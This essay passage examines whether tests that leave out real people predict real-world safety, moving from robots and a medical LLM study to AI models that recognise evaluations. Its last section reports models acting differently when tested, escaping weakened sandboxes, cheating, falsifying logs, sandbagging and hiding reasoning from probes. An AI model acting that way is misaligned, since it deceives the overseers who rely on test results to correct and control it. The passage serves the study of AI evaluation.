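The car's brakes, steering and motor carried out the software's commands. Cruise explained in its recall notice that the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and responded by moving the car out of traffic. This is sensible after most minor collisions, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The car moved as it would have on a test track, but the movement was dangerous because of where the woman was, which the software didn't take into account.

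Better simulation of friction or contact would probably not have revealed the fault. The test needed to include a person under the car and to continue after the collision. A crash test that ends when the car stops records the braking distance and impact speed, but not the car's next decision. Cruise's cars had driven millions of miles without a driver, but people are so rarely trapped under a car that this experience gave the company little information about that situation. One trial with a dummy under the bumper might have provided it.

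Cruise changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a collision like this one. Staying still is clearly right when someone may be trapped, but the change makes the car more likely to block the road after collisions in which nobody is trapped. How often the car should stay still depends on how reliably it can distinguish the two situations, and outward-facing sensors on its roof and sides are badly placed to detect what is beneath it.

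## Whether leaving people out removes what decides safety

A crash-test dummy can stand in for a person's body, but not for a person who forgets to mention a symptom, rushes to finish a shift or trusts a machine too much. If safety depends on a machine and its situation together, such behavior should often decide whether someone gets hurt, and a test without people would miss it. Suchman's photocopier recordings can't show how often misunderstandings change the outcome. To find out, researchers have to test the same machine with and without people.

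### Deciding whether to call an ambulance

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, did this for medical advice from language models. They asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having a medical problem at home. Three doctors had written ten scenarios, one of them about a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They revised the scenarios until all three agreed on which of five options, from self-care to calling an ambulance, the patient should take. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

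The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Participants chose one of the five options and named the conditions they had considered. Each did at most two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

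They also gave the models the full text of each scenario and asked them the same questions directly, 60 times per scenario.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the people using a model named one, about 47% of the control group would have.

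A hospital that had tested only the models would have wrongly expected them to help patients a great deal. But the study doesn't show that the models led people into more dangerous choices. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was, and those using models did so about as much as the others. Leaving people out of the test therefore hid the models' lack of benefit on the decision that matters most for safety.

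In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, well below the models' rate when they were given the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the user's first message left out information the model needed. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. A doctor would have asked about other symptoms, because doctors know that patients can't tell which ones matter.

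About half of the relevant suggestions then did not appear in the participant's final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. Participants also had fewer chances to include a correct condition because their lists were shorter, which may explain some of the gap.

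The models themselves caused some of the failures. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. A tester who used a single standard description of the headache would probably have seen only one of these answers.

Professionals have similar trouble. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and another in which language models improved doctors' diagnoses only marginally. In both studies, the AI did better alone than the doctors did with its help. Anyone who relies on a trained person as a safeguard, as the Danish Business Authority relies on its case workers, therefore can't assume that a good reviewer and a good model will do well together.

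### Patients made of software

Recruiting people takes time, so developers would like to replace them with simulated users. Bean and colleagues tried this by telling a language model to act as the patient and consult a second model. They ran 300 conversations, ten for each combination of model and scenario.

The simulated patients did better than real people, choosing the right option 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right option or all ten chose a wrong one.

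Simulated users might still be useful if they struggled with the same scenarios as real people. To check, the researchers fitted a line that predicts the real score on a scenario from the simulated one. For choosing the right option, the slope was 0.33 with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+. With a slope of 0.33, if simulated users score 30 points higher on one scenario than on another, we should expect real users to score only about 10 points higher. Each slope's margin of error was nearly as large as the slope itself, or larger. For naming conditions, the slopes were about zero or slightly negative, so the simulated scores didn't help predict which scenarios people would find hard.

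Exam scores were also a poor guide to how well people did when using a model. The researchers took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a popular set of medical exam questions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right.

Simulating people therefore worked less well here than simulating physics does for robots, where a good simulator can at least show which of two policies is better. The result counts against this particular way of simulating patients. Instructing the simulated patient to be vague, forget symptoms and ignore half the advice might well produce more realistic scores. But a developer would have to study real people to learn how often they do each of these things.

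The study has other limits. The researchers registered the human experiment in advance but added the tests without people afterwards. They collected the data between August and October 2024, and developers have released far more capable models since. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. A model that asked about the missing symptoms would address one of the problems they found, but it wouldn't necessarily help people recognise the best suggestion.

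*MentalHospital* (2026) tested 12 language models, 8 experts and 14 medical trainees in a virtual psychiatric hospital with simulated patients. On five objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees beat the strongest specialised medical model by an average of 27 percentage points, and the experts beat it by 37. This is a fairer comparison than an exam, because the clinicians worked in the same environment as the models. However, the experts scored only 1.22 for expressing empathy, compared with 2.16 for the best models. The experts may have seen little point in comforting patients who don't exist. If so, the simulation changed how the clinicians behaved as well as leaving out real patients.

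### The same robot on two kinds of ward

Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in organizations*, studied a hospital where a robot made deliveries on its own. Staff in the post-partum units, which care for mothers after birth, made the robot part of their routine, but in the medical units it disrupted the work and staff resisted it.

According to *A robot as a co-worker?* (Boinot, 2010), cancer staff often had to drop what they were doing to take a patient to the operating room. The robot came at fixed times and couldn't do its job if nobody was there to load it with linen. Post-natal staff had fewer emergencies, and somebody was always around to load it.

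Because the robot was the same in both places, its design can't explain the difference. This supports the view that performance depends on the situation, but not all the relevant circumstances were human. Mutlu and Forlizzi also blame heavy traffic and clutter in the robot's path for breakdowns in the medical units. An engineer could easily put trolleys in a test corridor, but it would be harder to reproduce a nurse who won't tolerate interruptions because a patient is getting worse.

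Hospitals still run into these problems. According to Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, the founders of Diligent Robotics started the company in 2017 on the idea that a robot could handle busy hallways and respond to people in a "socially intelligent" way. Nurse.org's *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*, about a programme that ended with the removal of its robots, advises hospitals to check that a robot fits existing workflows, that nurses see some value in it, and that it can use the lifts. Georgadarellis and colleagues (2026) conclude that robots in nursing are best suited to auxiliary and background roles for now.

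None of these sources reports that a robot injured anyone. They are mainly evidence about usefulness, but usefulness and safety can be hard to separate in a hospital, where a late delivery might be a patient's medicine. A nurse who has learned to ignore the robot's announcements may also ignore an important one.

### Children and the people who built the robot

Brščić and colleagues studied a robot in a shopping centre where children got in its way. Their work raises a problem that ordinary safety tests overlook. A robot that always stops for people won't run into them, but children can easily trap it. An adult tester who steps in front of the robot once will record the stop as a success. If children find that it stops every time, they may call some friends over. If the robot then blocks a doorway, the rule that protects the children has created a hazard for everyone else, as Waymo's stationary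 cars did in San Francisco.

A preschool study shows that bringing a robot to real children doesn't necessarily remove the influence of its builders. *When a robot is social* (Alač, Movellan and Tanaka, 2011) describes more than two years of visits with RUBI, a robot for toddlers. RUBI's designers used the preschool as a workshop because they didn't want to build another robot that worked only in a laboratory. During the visits, they played games and sang with the children.

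On one visit, the robot's computers wouldn't start. The lead researcher and a teacher sat with their backs to the robot and taught two toddlers how to hand over toys. A third child's silent behaviour then drew everyone's attention back to the robot, and the group began to treat it as a participant although it was doing nothing. Another time, an experimenter pretended to lose interest in the robot, and the toddlers became indifferent to it.

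The researchers chose these two episodes because something had gone wrong or they had deliberately changed the routine, so we can't infer from them how much the adults usually contributed. But if the children took their cue from the adults, the adults were partly responsible for a successful visit, and a preschool that bought the robot wouldn't get those adults with it. Similarly, in more serious trials, engineers who supervise the first weeks of a machine they built in a factory may quietly prevent mistakes that the factory's own staff would not anticipate.

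### Fewer broken bones and more sprains

Haste is hard to study in a laboratory because it usually comes from targets, managers and customers. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025) instead compared injury records from Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Robots were associated with a 40% decrease in severe injuries and a 77% increase in non-severe ones.

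George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) describes severe injuries as those that keep people off work, such as broken bones and bad falls. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains, strains and harm from repeated movements, often lead to lighter duties but no days off. Severe injuries fell because robots do the heavy lifting and long walks. Non-severe injuries rose most sharply in busy periods such as Amazon's annual Prime Day sale and the winter holidays.

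The researchers attribute at least part of the rise to a faster pace of work. They also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People in the robotic warehouses described the work as less exhausting, but some said they had to pick items two to three times as fast as workers elsewhere. People in the robotic warehouses also found the work more repetitive, and some said they "zone out".

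Whether total injuries rise depends on how common each kind was to begin with. The table applies the study's percentages to two imaginary warehouses that each have 150 injuries a year before the robots arrive.

| | Severe | Non-severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse A before | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Warehouse A after | 60 | 88.5 | 148.5 |
| Warehouse B before | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Warehouse B after | 30 | 177 | 207 |

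Warehouse A is clearly better off, with 40 fewer severe injuries and about 38 more non-severe ones. Warehouse B has 20 fewer severe injuries but 77 more non-severe ones, so it is better off only if a severe injury is nearly four times as bad as a non-severe one. Some people would think so, but non-severe injuries aren't necessarily trivial, since a damaged wrist can hurt for years even if the worker never misses a day.

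The definitions may also help explain an apparent contradiction. Engadget reports that Reveal, a publication of the Center for Investigative Reporting, found a 50% higher rate of serious injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its others between 2016 and 2019. If Reveal counted injuries that led to lighter duties as serious, its figure would combine the two categories that Burtch and colleagues separate. But this could explain the whole difference only if non-severe injuries had been about 3.3 times as common as severe ones before the robots arrived. Otherwise, the robotic warehouses probably differed in other ways too, such as how busy they were.

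Burtch and colleagues compared warehouses with and without robots, so we can't tell from their study whether the boundary around the robots itself moved harm to the workers outside it. Their results suggest that the robots removed some harm and added a different kind. A fence can stop a robot from hitting a worker, but it doesn't limit how quickly the robot brings the next item. The added injuries may not appear in records of robot accidents, because a search of injury reports for the word "robot" is unlikely to find a strained shoulder at a packing table.

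A safety engineer could treat the pace of work as another condition and limit it. Calculating the limit would be no harder than calculating a robot's stopping distance, but employers would have much less reason to accept it. They buy warehouse automation because it can make a site two to four times as productive, and a strict limit on the pace would reduce that gain. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, argues that Amazon's emphasis on speed affects every part of its business. If that is right, the robots aren't the only cause of the faster pace, and changing them won't be enough to slow it down. OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* recommends involving workers in the design from the start, and cites Thomas Kochan of MIT, who argues that companies should design jobs and technology together.

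### Bringing people into the test

A defender of confinement can accept all of this and reply that testers should put people inside the boundary. The medical study supports this reply, because Bean and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which nobody was ill and still found a problem that exams and simulated patients had missed. They paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total. The researchers' time would have cost far more, but a company that can afford to train a language model can afford to test it with a thousand people.

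Testing how people behave in danger is harder. Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech staged an emergency for their 2016 study, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. Each participant first interacted with a robot in an ordinary task and saw how it behaved. The researchers then used fire alarms and artificial smoke to create urgency, and the participant had to decide whether to follow the robot's instructions.

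The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers could get participants not to follow the robot only by having it make mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it the wrong way, in some cases towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

This is good evidence that testers can study people's trust in a robot within a controlled setting. A test in an empty building would have shown that the robot sometimes went the wrong way, but not that people would follow it. The experimenters could also vary when the robot made its mistakes and compare the effects, which nobody could do in a real fire. And the result undermines the common safety assumption that people will stop relying on a machine once it is obviously wrong.

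But the study also shows how a controlled setting can affect the behavior of the people in it. The researchers suggested that participants may have known they weren't in danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. They also wondered whether their participants, who were young university students, trusted technology more than other people would. The first three explanations arise from the test itself. Someone who follows a robot to please an experimenter wouldn't have that reason in a real fire, so the study may exaggerate how much people trust robots. It may also understate their trust, because a frightened person who can't see the exit may welcome any guidance. We can't tell which without a more convincing simulated emergency, and no ethics committee would approve one realistic enough to settle the question.

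Each participant in the experiment also decided alone, whereas a real building may be full of people. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) says that people in emergencies tend to form crowds and follow them calmly. One person's decision to trust or distrust a faulty robot might therefore determine whether the whole crowd follows it.

Testers also have to choose the right people. *ARTOO-DARTU* (2026) describes a study of people and a robot doing a warehouse task with augmented reality, which adds digital information to what a headset wearer sees. The researchers acknowledge that their participants weren't warehouse workers, that the task was more like a game, and that the room lacked many of the things a worker must watch out for. The last omission matters because the added graphics can hide a real hazard. The researchers cite US figures for 2023 that link at least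 180 warehouse injuries to an obstructed view, and they recommend repeating the study with warehouse workers in a real warehouse.

Engineers may not notice that they have left out particular kinds of people. For *The fabrication of humanoid robots*, Kalthoff and Link (2025) spent 12 weeks in three German robotics laboratories and conducted 13 interviews with roboticists. They found that roboticists worked with a general idea of a human being and treated differences such as origin, gender and religion as irrelevant. That may do no harm when a robot is learning to open a cupboard door, as these robots were. It is riskier for a robot that gives spoken instructions to people who speak different languages, or that has to guess whether an old man is pausing or has stopped.

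Working habits are the hardest thing to reproduce in a test because they take a long time to form. A participant in a one-hour study can misunderstand a machine or trust it too much, but hasn't had time to get bored with it, find shortcuts or develop a sore wrist. Burtch and colleagues needed records from working warehouses to find the extra sprains. A company could look for the same pattern in a supervised trial if the trial included a busy season, used the company's ordinary staff and targets, and counted injuries that didn't lead to a day off.

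## Whether an AI model behaves the same when it can tell it is being tested

Some of the people who followed Robinette's faulty robot may have done so because they thought the experiment required it. Psychologists already knew of this problem. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) argued that participants try to work out what an experiment is for, and that their guesses affect what they do. AI developers now have a similar problem, because their models can often tell a test from ordinary use.

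### Guessing what an experiment is for

Martin Orne, who studied hypnosis at Harvard Medical School, looked for a task that people would refuse or soon abandon when they weren't hypnotised, but he couldn't find one. In one attempt, people received 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each. The experimenter took their watches and said he would return eventually. He gave up after five and a half hours, while they were still working. In another version, people had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they still tended to go on for several hours. Afterwards they said they had thought it was an endurance test or something similar. These were informal trials with three or four people in each group.

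Orne thought that participants want a study to succeed, so they look for its purpose and behave in a way that supports it. He used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that suggest the purpose, including campus rumours, the laboratory and the procedure itself.

To measure the effect of such cues, Orne used procedures from sensory deprivation experiments without depriving anyone of sensation. Participants spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group signed release forms and had a red panic button. A control group of ten had no button and believed they were there only for comparison. The groups differed in the direction Orne had predicted on 13 of 14 measures. Only six of the differences were significant even by his lenient test, though the overall result was much stronger. The forms and the button may therefore explain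 some of the effects other researchers had attributed to sensory deprivation.

Very obvious cues can have the opposite effect. Orne suspected that participants who become fully aware of what the experimenter wants may overcompensate in trying to be honest. So recognising a test may not always make the subject look better.

None of this shows that an AI model wants to help science. But whatever the motive, the difficulty arises whenever a test contains cues that ordinary use lacks and behaviour depends on them.

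### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

"Evaluation awareness" means a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, but people measure different things under that name.

To find out whether a model can recognise a test, researchers can show it transcripts from tests and from real use and ask which are which, as in Needham and colleagues' *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). A common score is the AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares how well tests can be detected from open models' behaviour and with probes, which are simple classifiers that look for a pattern in a model's internal activity. The probes nearly always did better. A model that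 sorts transcripts badly may therefore still carry information about which ones are tests.

Other researchers count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it seems to be in a test, either in its answer or in its chain of thought, the working it writes out first. These counts can be too low. Orne had the same problem when he asked participants what they had guessed, because they knew that guessing too much could disqualify their results, and the experimenter didn't want to lose the data either. A model can leave something out without any such motive, because its chain of thought doesn't necessarily include everything that affects its answer.

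Neither measurement shows that the model acts differently when it recognises a test. A model could recognise every test and still behave exactly as it does in ordinary use. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this "evaluation invariance". The model's test results would then be good evidence, because confinement distorts performance only if recognising the test changes what the model does.

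Suppose a model deletes other people's files in 20% of cases when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 60% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 8%. If the next version recognises 90% of tests, they will measure 2% and may conclude that it is four times as safe, even though both versions delete files equally often in real use.

### What developers have reported

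In September 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 occasionally remarked that a task looked like a test of alignment. They also found that this affected how often it misbehaved. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, traced such remarks through o3's training. During a stage meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training, the remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% of cases in alignment tests but stayed at zero in tests of ability.

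Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same year, called out its testers or refused to answer about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did.

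Anthropic also checks whether a model recognizes a test without saying so. An investigator examines the model's internal activity during an automated test, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence links recognition of the test to a choice the model made. According to cheema, 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

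A judge who reads one transcript can't see what the model would have done without recognising the test, so these figures don't measure how often recognition changed its behaviour. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how large the effect is or whether it makes the model look better or worse. The complaint is fair, because a reader who learns only that the share rose to 43% can't tell which way to adjust the other results.

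Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox in more than 1,800 scenarios, usually with a task they could complete only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Some of this improvement could come from the models recognising the test. But Opus 5.5 escaped in 3.3% of scenarios, and its awareness score was almost the same as Mythos 5.1's. Unless the scores are very misleading, something else must explain most of the difference between those two.

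The trend extends beyond Anthropic. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being tested (reported by Constantin, 2026, in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

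### Changing what the model takes the situation to be

Comparing tests a model recognised with tests it didn't can mislead, because the tests that are easiest to recognise may also differ in other ways. A better comparison keeps the task the same and changes only whether the model treats it as a test.

The easiest way to check whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested is to tell it. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line to the prompt saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

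This result is striking, but it comes from one task tested over a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative. Besides identifying the task as a test, the added line states that behaviour is what counts, which might remind a model not to cheat even if it had already recognised the test. A line stating that the benchmark measures speed would help separate the two explanations.

The exact wording matters in other experiments as well. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to produce a particular marker when it treats a situation as a test. When researchers told the model that the situation was not an evaluation, the marker almost disappeared. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a company can also evaluate a model that is already in use.

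Researchers can also intervene inside the model, using activation steering. They compare the model's internal activity on test-like prompts with its activity on ordinary ones to find a direction, *v*, that separates the two. While the model runs, they replace its internal state *h* with *h* + λ*v*, without changing the prompt. A positive λ pushes the state towards "test" and a negative λ towards "ordinary use".

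When Anthropic suppressed patterns inside Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and sometimes misbehaved more. Transformer reports that it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test makes the model's ethical principles more prominent, and doesn't think the model was trying to fool anyone.

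*Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a discussion thread, quotes the system card of a later Claude model. According to the card, suppressing one direction in the model's internal state that distinguished testing from conversation moderately increased misbehaviour. Suppressing other directions, including random ones, had much smaller effects. The random directions are a useful control because changing a model's internal state might make it behave badly regardless of what the direction represents.

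The effect can also be the opposite. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports that steering a small Llama model changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points. The model became safer when steered towards deployment and riskier when steered towards evaluation. Steering in random directions again did not reproduce the effect. In three other models, a gentler form of steering had almost no effect.

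*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that the steering direction for "test" may overlap with the one that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Suppressing the "test" direction could then weaken refusals directly, even if recognising tests had no effect on behaviour. Steering with a random direction as a control doesn't rule this out, because a random direction is unlikely to overlap with refusal in the same way.

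Adding a line to the prompt avoids this problem but may give the model extra information, as in peralice's experiment. Because the two methods have different faults, the evidence would be more convincing if both changed the same model's behaviour on the same task in the same direction.

### Doing worse in the test

A study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI published on 3 November 2026, found that models behaved worse in a safety test than in real use, the opposite of what most people worry about. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the study compared how six models responded to warnings in the test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The test is called "Respecting Warnings", and a test of the same name appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so the result bears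 on tests that the company uses to assess its models.

All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, their output stated that they were in an evaluation, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

The models' success rate seems to have depended heavily on what they inferred the test was for. They succeeded in 46.1% of all attempts, but in 61.3% of those where they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings. Where they inferred that it was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, they succeeded in only 22.8%. This makes sense, because the right response to a planted instruction is to ignore it, so a model that mistakes a warning for one will ignore the warning. Orne's participants could go wrong in a similar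 way if they guessed the wrong hypothesis.

The wrong guess may not explain the whole gap. Any warnings that looked especially suspicious could have led to more wrong guesses and also been harder to handle. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test and real cases match only roughly and that six models are too few for firm conclusions.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better scores on the test still tended to do better in real use. The test is therefore useful in much the same way as a good robot simulator, which can rank two policies correctly while getting both failure rates wrong.

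A model might also do worse on a test on purpose. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's concern that a model could "sandbag" a test of dangerous abilities, for example to improve its chances of release. thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra did something like this in biology tests, where its results were uneven, but uneven progress in biology would produce much the same results.

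### Making tests harder to recognise

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard. This removes clues such as made-up company names, but more capable models notice smaller inconsistencies. OpenAI warns that a new generation of models may easily recognise a test environment that seemed real to the previous one. Testers therefore have to keep updating their environments, which makes scores harder to compare over time.

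Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* also describes deployment simulation, in which developers take real conversations with an older model and have the new one respond instead. In about one in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Figures like this are much easier to interpret than a score on deliberately tricky tasks.

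If the new model does something the old one didn't, such as opening a different file, the records don't contain the response. OpenAI therefore has another model make one up from a snapshot of the files and the recorded tool calls. A mistake in the made-up response can reveal to the new model that it is being tested. Real conversations, like road trials, also include too few rare failures to study.

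Developers can look for rare failures by writing tests based on past incidents. OpenAI reports that when a model improved on such tests, it also behaved more safely in real use. This is the kind of check Singh and colleagues want when they ask for a reason to expect test results to hold elsewhere. But these tests are poor at finding failures that nobody has seen yet. OpenAI therefore also gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to search for new ones. The agents change a task, watch what the model does and try again. They have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. This kind of search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen in ordinary use.

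Checking a model's internal activity could reveal that it recognises a test even when it doesn't say so. Overlapping directions are one problem with this check, and another is that it may stop working if developers train against it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that penalising a model for suspicious reasoning, or for what a probe detects, may teach it to avoid detection.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario. In a test that tempts a model to falsify logs, OpenAI saw metagaming fall from 54.9% to 2.7% between a late stage of o3's capabilities training and its release, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The result is hard to interpret because the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about the graders. The researchers are still working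 on a way to tell which happened.

### Talk about tests in the training data

A sceptic could say that all this reads too much into what models write. Their training data includes a great deal of text about AI safety tests, so a prompt that resembles a test may lead them to write about tests, just as a prompt that resembles a contract leads them to write legal language. In that case, what they write needn't reflect a lasting tendency to behave differently when observed.

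*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering increased talk about tests in Olmo 3 models at every stage of training, including the base stage, when a model has learned only to continue text. Some of the vocabulary models use in such talk looks borrowed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya noticed that the model they studied seemed to use "Redwood", as in the safety group Redwood Research, for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation.

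A model may also talk about tests because of a general tendency to please. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes models that became better at detecting signs of a test after training made them more sycophantic, meaning readier to conform to what people seem to expect. Steering a model towards sycophancy increased its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it towards scheming did. This resembles Orne's account of the participant who wants to be a good subject, and it is much less sinister than a plan to deceive the testers.

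But imitation of training data doesn't easily explain why o3's remarks about alignment tests became ten times as common during training that included no such tests. Longer answers don't explain it either, because in the log test metagaming increased while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

The sceptic has a stronger case for doubting that the tendency is stable. In one test, researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that a high score would block its release. The model talked about the evaluation more often as training went on. This increase did not occur when they told the model that it was being evaluated but that a low score would block its release. So how often the model talks about an evaluation depends on the incentives in the scenario as well as on whether it has been told about the evaluation.

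This is a good reason not to treat a remark about testing as evidence of a hidden aim, but it doesn't make the test results reliable. If one added sentence can cut cheating from 34% to 7%, the measured rate depends on wording that users won't reproduce, wherever the model learned to respond to it. Developers could also correct for a model that always behaved 10 points better in tests by subtracting 10 points from its score, but they can't do this when the size and direction of the gap change from one test to the next.
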